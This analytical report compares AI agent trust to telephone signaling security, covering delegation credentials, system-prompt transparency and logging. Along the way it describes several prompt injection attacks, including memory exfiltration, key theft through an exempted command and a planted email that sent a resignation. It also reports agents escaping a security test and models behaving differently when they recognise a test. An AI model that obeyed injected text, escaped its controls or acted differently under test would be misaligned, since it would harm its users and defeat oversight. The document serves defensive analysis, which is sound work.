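An agent can prove its identity without proving that it has permission for what it does, and this is clearest when nobody in the chain is dishonest. Ana's assistant asks the booking service for three nights in Lisbon at up to €400. The booking service's search form has a box for the price but none for cancellation terms, so her cancellation condition is not passed on. The hotel group's agent offers a nonrefundable room for €390, plus €24 in local taxes payable on arrival. The booking service accepts, as its contract with the hotel group allows. Ana has now agreed to pay €414 for a room she cannot cancel.

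Let *b* be this booking and *L* the set of bookings that Ana would allow. Let *S₁* be everything the booking service permits the assistant to request, and *S₂* everything the hotel group permits the booking service to buy. The two companies check that

b ∈ S₁ and b ∈ S₂

where ∈ means "is in". Ana needed someone to check that

b ∈ L

and nobody downstream of the assistant was in a position to, because *L* existed only in her message to it. Adding more identity checks would make the companies surer of *S₁* and *S₂*, and would not help with *L* at all.

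Carriers have the same problem with Diameter, where each one can confirm only the company before it in the chain, and with signed caller ID, where a valid signature doesn't show why someone is calling. Ana's case is a little worse because her conditions could change when two AI agents reword them and fit them into a search form, whereas a telephone number arrives as the same digits the caller dialed.

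The assistant could catch this particular mistake by comparing the confirmation with her request before paying. This is probably the easiest protection available today, but it works only if the confirmation is complete and truthful and the model detects the taxes.

### Permissions that travel with the request

A delegation credential is a signed record of what one party has allowed another to do for it, and is meant to carry the user's limits along the whole chain. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer wants agents to restart a payment program. The credential identifies the engineer, the agents acting for the engineer, the task, the one permitted action and the program it applies to. It also has an expiry time and is tied to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copied the credential without the key could not use it.

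A credential for Ana might permit one hotel booking in Lisbon, on fixed dates, for up to €400 including taxes, with free cancellation. Each company could pass on the same permission or a narrower one, but never a wider one. If *D₁* is what the assistant may do and *D₂* is what it lets the booking service do, then

D₂ ⊆ D₁ ⊆ L

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The hotel group's agent could check the signatures and refuse to sell a nonrefundable room, even if the booking service had never passed on that condition in its message. This is close to what Hardy wanted, since the permission would arrive attached to the request and the booking service could not substitute its own broader authority by accident.

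AGNTCY does not yet issue credentials of this kind. Its software enforces what AGNTCY calls standing authority, in which an administrator lists the tools an agent may use and marks those that need a person's approval. The travel company could let its assistant search freely but have someone approve every booking. The list is set per agent, however, so it stays the same whether Ana's limit is €400 or €4,000.

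The credentials would also leave some problems unsolved. Somebody has to turn Ana's sentence into precise limits before anyone signs them. If a language model does this and leaves out the taxes, every later company will enforce the wrong limit. Some wishes can't be turned into precise limits. AGNTCY concedes that a receiving system can check a named action and the thing it applies to, but cannot check a request against a general objective written in prose. Ana's request for "somewhere quiet" would have to stay in the conversation, where it can get lost as before.

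A credential that proves Ana will pay up to €400 also weakens her bargaining position, because a hotel group's agent that can read it has little reason to offer her a room for €320. A payment company could enforce the limit instead, so that the hotel learns only whether a charge succeeded. Ghumare notes that Google Cloud and PayPal are developing payment authorization alongside A2A. A payment company can block a charge of €414, but it would need to know more about the sale to block a nonrefundable booking.

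The receiver also has to choose to enforce the limits. A dishonest hotel agent could read a valid credential and still sell Ana the wrong room. She would then have to dispute the sale, but her signed evidence of what she had allowed would strengthen her case.

AGNTCY makes a larger claim for narrow permissions. It argues that tying authority to the agent instead of the task left open the path that OpenAI agents took in 2026, when they escaped a security test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The example seems poorly chosen because, by AGNTCY's own account, the agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, so they used access that nobody had granted them. Narrow permissions restrain an agent that uses all the access it has been given, but they do much less against one that breaks the software checking those permissions.

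### Standards in progress

MCP's maintainers acknowledge that its access rules don't fit agents well. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, as of November 16, says the rules assume a person who can give consent in a browser. Increasingly, the caller is an agent whose user is absent, or one that has created other agents and ought to give them less authority than it has. Many existing servers rely on pasted-in access keys or long-lived tokens, which are easy to steal.

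The maintainers are forming a working group on agent identity. It plans to finish a method for tying tokens to a key and to standardize how an agent connects, either as itself or on behalf of a user. The maintainers are also discussing how a server could tell whether a person is present. They have moved the next release from December 2026 to March 30, 2027, and describe the roadmap as current thinking that may change, so companies building agents now will have to make their own arrangements.

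Much of the underlying work is happening at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. One of its drafts covers how one company's software identifies itself to another's. Today, a travel company that wants its agent to use a partner's agent usually has to register with that partner and exchange a secret, then repeat this for every partner and every agent. Under the draft, the agent's software identifies itself with a web address, where the partner can look up its public keys. MCP already recommends this method when the two sides have no earlier arrangement.

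Carriers left Diameter's encryption off partly because they would have had to set it up with one partner at a time, so removing that chore may matter more than it seems. But the method proves only that the software's owner controls a web address, which anyone can buy for a few euros. Some of the task force's other drafts cover how to carry a record of the chain of calls within one company's systems, but Ana needs those on sharing authorization information between companies.

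### Resold access and leased addresses

The travel company may buy access to its model from a cloud platform or smaller reseller rather than directly from the provider that trained it. To the provider, a reseller's account can look rather like a leased global title. The account is real and its owner has permission to use it, but the business that wrote a given system prompt may be one of the reseller's customers. The provider has a reason to hesitate before suspending the account for one customer's abuse, because doing so would also cut off all the others.

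The comparison is limited because a leased global title gave access to phone users all over the world, while someone who buys resold model access can write instructions only for their own application. They can mistreat the people who use it, or use the model to help with some other crime, but the account gives them no power over Ana unless she uses their product.

Control is also more concentrated, because a provider can close an account on its own, cutting off access to the model. It can often examine the requests too, depending on the contract and on whose computers run the model.

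In one respect, resale is worse for the customer than a carrier's leasing out an address, which mostly endangered other carriers' customers. A dishonest reseller that relays messages between the travel company and the provider could harm its own customer by adding instructions to the system prompt or secretly substituting a cheaper model, and the travel company would see only the answers.

A lent agent identity would be a much closer parallel to the global title. If the booking service let a contractor's agent use its signed card and its connection to the hotel group, the hotel group would accept the contractor's requests as the booking service's own, since every signature would be valid. The contractor could then reach any company that trusted the booking service, and those companies would have no way of knowing that the contractor existed.

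<!-- Note to editor, not for print: This section leaves out Anthropic's constitution. The researcher's note records that the tool refused it as "not to be used" and said not to look for it under another address; the PDF supplied is the same document at another address, so I did not draw on it. If you can clear its use, the part on operators, users and unverified claims to speak for Anthropic still needs writing. NIST and the OpenID Foundation's agent identity work are also missing, because no pages covered them, and the comparison of resold access with leased global titles is reasoning without a source on resale. -->

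## Can outsiders check what was sent over a trusted channel?

People whose phones are tracked through the signaling network see nothing unusual, and independent researchers normally have no access to the network's traffic. Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* (April 2026) is a rare outside audit, which was possible because four companies in the industry shared their records. Cellusys makes signaling firewalls, Telenor Linx carries signaling between countries, and P1 Security and Roaming Audit specialize in network security and roaming data.

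### Two tracking campaigns

On November 25, 2024, someone spent about four hours trying to locate the phone of a company executive in the Middle East whose carrier described them as a "VVIP". The requests used the names of eleven carriers in nine countries. When the firewall blocked requests sent over SS7, the sender tried Diameter, then went back to SS7. Citizen Lab does not report that any of the requests succeeded.

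The researchers then searched older firewall records for the same technical habits, such as how the sender numbered its messages. They linked the sender to more than 500 attempts since November 2022 to track phones from countries including Norway, Thailand and South Africa.

The second campaign came to light on February 11, 2025. The sender made ordinary location requests and also tried a hidden text message that would have made the phone's SIM card report its location. The firewall blocked that message. Citizen Lab linked the addresses involved to more than 15,700 tracking attempts since October 2022.

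One of those addresses belonged to Telenabler, the Swedish company whose leasing business Citizen Lab had described in 2023. The researchers counted over 1,700 further attacks from that address between October 2023 and April 2025, so publicity had evidently not been enough to stop them.

Citizen Lab thinks commercial surveillance companies serving governments probably ran both campaigns. It found overlaps between the second campaign and Fink Telecom, including attempts on the same days, but could not rule out that someone had forged the addresses.

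### Declared and observed routes

Carriers file descriptions of their networks with GSMA so that roaming partners know how to connect to them. Each description lists the transit companies that carry the carrier's signaling. For each SS7 request, Citizen Lab compared the companies listed by the carrier it appeared to come from with the company that had actually brought it onto the international network.

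The report lists ten source addresses belonging to eight carriers. Requests from five of the addresses came through a transit company that the carrier had not declared. Two of these five addresses belonged to Telenabler, two to carriers in Cambodia and one to a carrier in Mozambique. Citizen Lab takes the mismatches as a strong sign that a third party was sending the requests.

That is a reasonable inference, though a carrier could also have changed transit companies without updating its filing. A match is even less conclusive. One address, from Airtel in Rwanda, used its declared route, yet the firewall records since 2022 link it to more than 600 events, all of them location tracking. A lessee who sends messages through the carrier's usual connection would always pass this test.

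Diameter messages carry a list of the equipment that relayed them. In the two campaigns, these lists repeatedly led to three carriers: 019Mobile in Israel, Tango Networks in Britain and Airtel Jersey in the Channel Islands, now owned by Sure. The attackers had manipulated some entries, so the researchers also checked the private network's directory. It listed Tango's equipment but not 019Mobile's, although routing data showed that other networks could reach 019Mobile through a larger Israeli carrier. The evidence is therefore stronger against Tango's equipment than against 019Mobile's.

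Transit companies could have caught some of this earlier. One request was labeled as coming from a Thai carrier's equipment on a Chinese carrier's network, but the transit company Syniverse delivered it. Citizen Lab says such companies should reject messages containing contradictory information.

### The carriers' replies

Citizen Lab wrote to the three carriers on Friday, April 17, 2026, and asked them to reply by noon the following Wednesday. Deibert, the group's director, asked Tango whether the equipment was in its network and, if Tango had leased the address out, who was renting it (Deibert, 2026). The report records no reply.

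019Mobile denied any connection. Its head of IT and security, Nagar (2026), wrote that neither 019Mobile nor the larger carrier it relies on recognized the equipment, and that the larger carrier would have rejected such messages. He asked for the underlying traffic records so that the two companies could investigate further. He also wrote that "no risk to our customers has been identified", which Commsrisk criticized because the people at risk were other carriers' customers.

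Sure (2026) acknowledged leasing signaling services to a few specialist providers for purposes such as detecting fraud and sending login codes. It said it did not lease access "directly or knowingly" for tracking people, which does not rule out tracking by a lessee, or a lessee's customer, without Sure's knowledge. Sure said it was investigating and had told its regulators, but that it would have to consider its contracts and data protection duties before deciding whether it could answer the questions.

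The carriers had only five days, including a weekend, to search old traffic records, so their failure to answer fully in that time is not evidence of guilt. Finding out who rents a particular address should be quicker, but that information is in a private contract, and Citizen Lab cannot make a carrier disclose it.

Citizen Lab cautions that an attack from a carrier's address does not show that the carrier took part, and its report does not directly attribute either campaign to a government or company. Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection FAQ* (2026) adds that the group has not yet found ordinary users among the targets. But the group could see only the traffic that its partners recorded and chose to share, and other researchers would need the same companies' help to repeat the work.

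### The Greek wiretaps

In an earlier case, Vodafone Greece owned the trusted equipment and also kept most of the evidence. In 2004 and early 2005, someone tapped the phones of about 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister, several other ministers, the mayor of Athens and a US embassy employee. The intruders used a function in the company's telephone exchanges that was meant for police wiretaps under warrant.

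*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) explains that Ericsson, which made Vodafone's exchanges, supplied lawful wiretapping in two parts. One part copied the calls, and the other recorded each authorized request so that an auditor could compare the requests with the active taps and find any unauthorized taps. Vodafone had received the first part in a 2003 software upgrade but had not bought the second.

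The intruders added their own software to the exchanges and used the copying function directly. Their software kept its list of tapped numbers in a hidden part of the memory and could switch off the command log. It ran for more than five months. In January 2005, an update to it accidentally blocked some text messages, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find out why.

Ericsson found the hidden software and the tapped numbers in copies of the exchanges' memory, which the exchanges made at regular intervals. Older copies helped show when the tapping had taken place.

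Finding the culprits required other records, and most of those were gone:

- The exchanges kept their command logs for only five days, because Vodafone wanted the storage space for billing data.
- An upgrade in July 2005, during the investigation, erased the access logs on two of the three servers that controlled the exchanges. Vodafone had kept no backups, contrary to its own policy.
- Vodafone destroyed the visitors' book for one site after the usual six months, although it covered the period when someone had changed the software.

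Vodafone also shut down the hidden software as soon as it found it, which probably warned the intruders. Investigators lost the chance to locate the phones that were receiving the copied calls. The Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million in December 2006. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote their article, nobody had established who was responsible for the wiretapping.

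A company can lose evidence without a cover-up, just by following its ordinary deletion schedule. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest monitoring the exchange from a separate computer with its own software, so that an intruder who controls the exchange cannot alter the records. The firewall records Citizen Lab used in 2026 were similarly protected because they came from the networks that received the requests, where the senders could not erase them.

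### Who keeps an AI agent's instructions

An operator normally has a copy of the system prompt it wrote. If a provider runs the model, the provider's servers also receive the prompt, and how long the provider keeps it depends on the contract. An operator that runs a downloaded model on its own computers may have the only copy.

The provider's own system messages are harder to check, since other companies may not receive them. When someone changed Grok's prompt in May 2025, the public had to rely on xAI's account of what happened.

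A telephone signaling message travels from one carrier to another, so the receiving carrier can keep a record that the sender does not control. A system prompt has no such independent recipient, because the company that runs the model also keeps the logs. The closest equivalent to the receiving carrier is an outside service that the agent uses, such as the booking service that Ana's travel assistant contacted. That service can record the agent's requests, but it usually cannot see the instructions behind them.

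Customers can see even less. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents. Developers had published agent-specific safety reports for only four of them, and 23 had no published results from outside testing. Known security incidents or concerns had been published for just five. Most developers did not make even these disclosures, which are much more general than a log of instructions.

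### What providers publish

*System Prompt Transparency* (Future of Life Institute, November 2025) compared eight AI companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their main products. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did not, though some may have changed their policies since.

Anthropic has published prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 and committed to logging its changes to them, but the published text is incomplete. In 2025 Willison reported that it omitted the descriptions of the model's tools, which also influence what the model does. According to *System prompts*, a page on Anthropic's developer site, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the other versions, including those for chats with web search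 on. Readers therefore cannot learn from the page exactly what instructions Claude has when it reads web pages, which is when strangers' text is most likely to reach it.

The published updates also don't apply to Anthropic's programming interface, where operators supply their own prompts.

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the May 2025 incident. Its collection has included the text that xAI places ahead of requests made through its programming interface. This is useful to operators, who might otherwise not know that xAI had added instructions to their products.

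Outsiders can read a system prompt that a company publishes, but they have to trust the company that the model received the same text. In July 2025, xAI blamed a series of antisemitic answers from Grok partly on a sentence in its system prompt. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this sentence was not in the prompts xAI had published. He concluded that xAI's manual process for updating the published prompts was inadequate, and suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use.

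Outsiders sometimes try to check by getting a model to reveal its prompt. *System Prompts Leaks*, an unofficial collection, includes text attributed to products from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Such text is weak evidence, because a model may repeat its instructions inaccurately or produce text from another source. When one user appeared to have extracted Grok 4 Heavy's prompt, Willison could not rule out that the model had found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt on the web.

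### The case for secrecy

Companies have several reasons to keep their prompts private. An operator may have spent months refining a prompt that competitors could copy if it were published. A published prompt can also show attackers which rules they have to get around, much as Bell's publications helped people build blue boxes. A bank, for example, shouldn't publish instructions that list the signs of fraud its assistant looks for. The model's full input may also include a customer's name, location, past conversations or private email, so publishing all of it would be a serious breach of privacy.

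The privacy argument is strongest for the parts of the input about a particular customer. A company can leave those out and still publish its standing instructions, as Anthropic and xAI do. Their experience suggests that publishing a general chatbot's prompt does no obvious commercial damage, though an operator whose whole product depends on a clever prompt has more to lose.

A company cannot count on keeping a prompt secret from attackers. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a 2025 news article, reports that people had used prompt injection to expose Microsoft's instructions to its Bing chatbot, including one to keep its internal name, Sydney, secret. Secrecy may still delay attackers, but it also prevents customers from discovering instructions that work against them, which may be why Igor Babuschkin of xAI said that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to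 do".

These are mostly arguments against publication. They are much weaker reasons for a company to keep no record, or to refuse to show one to an auditor bound by confidentiality. If nobody who could check the information is allowed to see it, the public has only assertions to rely on, as with the telecommunications report that CISA withheld for more than four years.

A company could also make its system prompts checkable without publishing them. It would compute a digital fingerprint of each prompt, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and deposit the fingerprint with an outside body on the day the prompt goes into use. If a dispute arose later, the company could show the prompt to a court or auditor, who would compute the fingerprint again and see whether it matched. This would expose any later edits but would not prove that the company had given that prompt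 to the model, so an auditor would also need to inspect the software that sends prompts.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring providers to hand over system prompts. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a report on each of the most advanced models. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that the report must include the system prompt and describe how the model should prioritize different kinds of instructions. The report goes to the EU's AI Office before the model reaches the market, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

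This gives a regulator something to compare with a company's later claims, but it has large gaps. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, although those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the European Commission could begin demanding information and access to models only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it uses those powers. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the safety chapter covers models rather than the products that businesses build with them, so it doesn't cover an operator's prompt. A prompt filed before release also would not reveal a change that an employee made several months later.

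The AI Act also requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be able to record events automatically. The companies responsible must keep these logs for at least six months. The rules do not single out system prompts, and an assistant that books hotels or sorts email would not normally count as high-risk.

American state laws focus on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents. Illinois has added a requirement for independent audits. None of these laws requires developers to keep a history of system prompts. The overnight change to Grok would almost certainly not have counted as a reportable incident in California, because nobody died or came close to dying. An auditor in Illinois might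 ask how a developer controls changes to its prompts, but could examine last year's prompts only if the developer had kept them.

### What a useful record would hold

The telephone cases suggest what someone investigating an AI agent would need.

| What to record | Evidence from the telephone cases | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Five of ten addresses sent requests by an undeclared route, so the address alone was not enough | The employee or account that submitted the text, and the software that delivered it |
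| Claimed authority | One request named a Thai carrier's equipment and a Chinese carrier's network | The role label, and which software assigned it |
| Content | Copies of the Greek exchanges' memory revealed the tapped numbers | The exact text, including tool descriptions and stored notes |
| Resulting action | Firewall records showed what a request asked for and whether the firewall blocked it | Each tool call, and who or what approved it |
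| A keeper other than the sender | Receiving networks kept records that the attackers could not erase | The provider, for an operator's prompts; an outside body, for the provider's own |

Linking an instruction to an action is harder for an AI agent than for a telephone exchange, which receives a request and responds to it. An agent's log can show which emails the model had read without showing which one led to a payment. CaMeL records where each value came from, which could help investigators trace the payee's address to a particular email. They could also rerun the model without the suspicious text to see whether it still made the payment, if the company had kept the same version of the model.

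Who keeps the record matters most for the provider's own instructions. The provider often has a copy of an operator's prompt, so investigators at least have two versions to compare. To check the provider's own instructions this way, they would need an outside body to hold the text or its fingerprint.

A complete log of what agents read would contain millions of people's private messages, and anyone who broke into it could read them. The Greek intruders had likewise exploited a function meant for lawful investigations. A system prompt is usually short, changes occasionally and is the same for many customers, so a company could keep every version for years at little cost and delete customers' messages much sooner. Keeping records for five days would not have been enough in Greece, where the tapping went on for more than five months before anyone noticed.

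## Is a smaller set of trusted parties still an improvement?

A record of who wrote an instruction is most useful when somebody can act against that person. The sender of a hostile email may be anonymous and abroad, and can open another account in minutes. An employee who edits a system prompt, or a business that pays for developer access, is much easier to find and stop. This is the main argument for trusting fewer people, even if some of them will abuse that trust.

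### Known names and higher costs

Anyone can write a web page, but probably only dozens of people at a large provider can change its system messages. The provider can check their backgrounds, require a second person to approve each change, and fire anyone who bypasses that approval. Operators sign contracts, so a provider can close their accounts and their customers may be able to sue them.

The same approach can work for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and listing it in a registry. It also recommends that systems refuse any agent or key not in the registry, and that staff regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. Nobody could keep such a registry of everyone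 whose text an agent might read.

Attackers also have to work harder to reach a trusted channel than to send an injected email, which takes almost no effort. They may need to steal a credential, get a job or build a reputation, as the developer of the fake Postmark server did by first releasing 15 harmless versions.

This assumes that the trusted group is small. A skill marketplace that lets strangers publish gives them a privileged position without the vetting that was supposed to justify it, and anyone whose text an agent reads may influence what it stores in memory. The argument for moving trust is therefore much stronger for system prompts than for skills or memory.

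### When the trusted party is compromised

The Australian guidance also describes what can go wrong at an invented company whose agent handles purchasing. The company gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's decisions. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, which lets the attacker change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

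Even for a single user, one false instruction can affect many conversations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security groups, describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app through which a malicious document or website could plant instructions in the app's memory. The app would then send all of the user's later conversations to the attacker. Without the memory feature, the attacker would have needed a new injection for each conversation.

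Labeling something as trusted can also discourage people from checking it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its developers had exempted one common network command. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent use that command to send out a developer's secret keys without approval. People grant exemptions to avoid unnecessary approval requests, and this one presumably spared users many of them.

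Data can be trusted without anyone deciding to trust it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that one design, FIDES, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. They call the assignment of these labels the trusted base of every such defense, and found it poorly specified in every system they surveyed.

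*Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, found that researchers treat these instructions as a defense, a route for attacks and something that needs protection. Some of the studies it covers report that an attacker who can write the system prompt needs nothing else to get around a model's safety training.

### A worked example

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of attack happens and how far it spreads. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the tradeoff.

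Suppose ten hostile items, such as emails containing injections, reach one person's agent each year. At first, 20 percent of them take over the session in which the agent reads them. After the provider trains the model to respect the instruction hierarchy, only 2 percent do. The training saves

10 × (0.20 − 0.02) = 1.8

single-session takeovers a year.

The training also makes the model more obedient to its trusted channel, even when an attacker controls that channel. Suppose the agent would have obeyed such an attacker in 60 percent of sessions before the training and obeys in 90 percent afterwards. Let c be the probability that someone compromises the channel in a given year, and R the number of sessions that the compromise reaches. The average added loss is

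(0.90 − 0.60) × c × R = 0.3cR

takeovers a year. The training does more good than harm while 0.3cR is below 1.8, or

cR < 6

If the yearly chance of a compromise is 1 percent, the break-even point is 600 sessions.

R has to count sessions with the same agent that receives the ten hostile items. A compromised system prompt might reach a million people, but the training would also protect those million people from hostile emails. The harm and the protection both grow with the number of users, so the break-even point stays at 600 sessions per person. On average, then, the number of users matters less than it seems to, and the time it takes to discover the compromise matters more. Someone who starts five sessions a day would reach 600 in about four months. People noticed the change to Grok's prompt within hours, whereas the Greek wiretaps went on for more than five months.

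The sum counts every takeover as equally harmful, which probably understates the risk of the trusted channel. People mostly used blue boxes to make free telephone calls, while access to the signaling network let thieves empty bank accounts. If a takeover through the trusted channel does ten times as much damage, the break-even point falls to a tenth of its previous value.

| Yearly chance of a compromise (invented) | Break-even sessions if both kinds of takeover are equally harmful | Break-even sessions if a trusted-channel takeover is ten times worse |
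|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 600 |
| 1% | 600 | 60 |
| 10% | 60 | 6 |

The timing of losses also matters, because a bank might survive losses spread over many years but not the same total in a single year. Hostile emails cause a steady trickle of takeovers, which a bank could budget for as it does for card fraud. At the break-even point of 600 sessions, where the average losses are equal, a compromised channel causes no extra harm in 99 years out of 100 and 180 extra takeovers per user in the remaining year.

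The value of c would not stay fixed either. Attackers who find that their emails no longer work have more reason to go after the trusted channel, which would raise c. But training that stops prompt injections also closes one route into the channel, since the attacker who altered Cline's software got the necessary credential through a prompt injection. Nobody has good data on which effect is larger.

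The sum also includes the harm from greater obedience but leaves out the benefit. System prompts are usually honest, and many contain rules that protect users. A model that follows those rules more reliably does some good every day, which could easily outweigh the harm from a rare compromise.

### Whether obedience has to rise

In this example, the training has a downside only because of the assumed rise from 60 to 90 percent. Evidence from Anthropic's models suggests that such a rise is possible but not inevitable.

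Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts, a small example of the trade-off. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had made large gains against injection and cooperated with misuse less than any other model it had tested. Misuse covers more than harmful system prompts, so the two results are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that a provider can make a model more resistant to strangers without making it obey everyone with more authority.

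These tests may make models look a little better than they are. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's report that when it suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test, the model cooperated modestly more with harmful system prompts. The model may therefore also cooperate more in real use than it does in tests.

Refusal also works best when the instruction is plainly harmful. A model may refuse to steal passwords, but an honest operator could ask it to recommend one brand of laptop or copy invoices to an outside accountant. An attacker who controls the system prompt can choose instructions like these, so c and R still matter even for a model that is good at refusing.

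### Limits of the telephone comparison

A telephone switch carries out any valid command, so whoever can send one controls it. A model can consider what an instruction asks and whether it makes sense, and it can refuse, which gives it some protection when the trusted channel fails.

The same ability makes the model open to persuasion. A telephone switch can't be persuaded, although phone phreaks did persuade telephone company staff. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people. In one 2025 example, which worked in half of the tests, an email posed as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and stated that the recipient's assistant was authorized to process employee records. According to OpenAI, filters usually miss such messages because recognizing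 one is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context.

AI companies can also remove a bad party more easily, since no one has the power to expel a carrier from SS7. Businesses can switch off their own agents too, and in August 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised them to keep an emergency shutdown, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. A business that switches off its email assistant can usually go back to handling email itself, whereas a carrier that disconnected from the signaling network would leave its customers abroad without service. This advantage will shrink as businesses come to depend on agents. A provider cannot revoke a model that people have already downloaded, and nobody can revoke the provider's own access to its model.

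The telephone network was better at keeping outsiders out. Whistling could not send a command over a converted trunk, whereas a model's learned ranking of instructions sometimes fails, and repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred.

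Prompt injection succeeds much less often against newer models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none of the attacks in 129 browser test scenarios succeeded against Claude Opus 5. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0 percent of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 set another company record for resistance on an outside benchmark. If this continues, the difference between a trained ranking and a physically separate channel may stop mattering for everyday tasks, though it would still matter where an attacker can make thousands of attempts or where a single success would be disastrous.

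### Britain's cybersecurity agency

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC post by David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, argues that prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection largely has. He writes that every attempt to teach a language model the difference between instructions and data adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

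David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy. He argues that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but can only make a language model's mistakes less likely and less damaging. He recommends using ordinary software to limit what the model can do, and warns buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

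He also endorses a simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and another developer: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let that stranger do. This is probably the easiest strong protection to add, but it would stop the assistant from putting a meeting proposed by email on the calendar.

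His reasoning explains why nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore an injection. It doesn't show how low the failure rate can go, and the post came out before models such as Opus 5. The NCSC itself helped write the Australian guidance, which recommends a clear instruction hierarchy as one of several layers of defense and advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. The agency's August advice came after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorized. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, with formal guidance still to come.

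### OpenAI's position

Two weeks after the NCSC's post, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gave much the same diagnosis. It compares prompt injection with online scams and says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But OpenAI was already selling an agent that could read any web page and act in the user's browser, so it responded differently from the NCSC and aims to keep making attacks harder to carry out.

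OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack its browser agent. The attacking model drafts an injection, tests it on a simulated copy of the agent, and revises it based on the response. In one attack it found, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that work. The attacking model has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's private reasoning, but a criminal needs only one attack that the model missed.

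By March 2026, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on limiting the damage from successful attacks. It compared an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds because some callers will inevitably deceive the worker. If a check in ChatGPT finds that information from a conversation is about to go to an outside party, it either asks the user or blocks the transfer.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility to users, because people can learn to recognize a scam but only OpenAI can fix its agent. The objection has some merit, since the December post advises users to stay logged out where possible, review confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. The limits OpenAI described in March are a better answer because most don't depend on the user being careful.

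The NCSC and OpenAI mostly agree about the technology but differ over how much remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI has a commercial reason to accept more risk. The NCSC has reason to accept less, because it sells no agents and would have to help respond to a wave of breaches.

### Researchers who favor enforced separation

Other researchers want the guarantee to come from software outside the model. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that training can make attacks succeed less often but can never guarantee that a model keeps commands separate from data. They consider enforcement by ordinary software necessary for trusting agents with important scientific work.

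*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes a similar view and recommends treating the model as untrusted. It analyzes 11 real attacks on agents and attributes them to failures to apply established security principles. It also makes a good argument for moving trust into written policies, which people can read and analyze before an attack. A tightened policy still forbids everything it did before, whereas retraining a model to fix one weakness can create another.

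Even so, these researchers don't claim separation is enough. False data can still end up in a legitimate action, as it can with CaMeL, and no one can yet prove that a formal policy matches what a user meant by an ordinary sentence.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a different gap, which is that fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved company but not from telling an approved one too much. For example, medical details that are appropriate in a health app breach privacy if the agent sends them to a restaurant's booking service. The proposed design places a checkpoint beside each agent to allow, edit or block everything it sends. Fixed rules decide the simple cases, and software that considers context decides the rest. A central system that the agents can't reach sets the policies, so whoever runs that system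 becomes another trusted party with power over every agent in the company.

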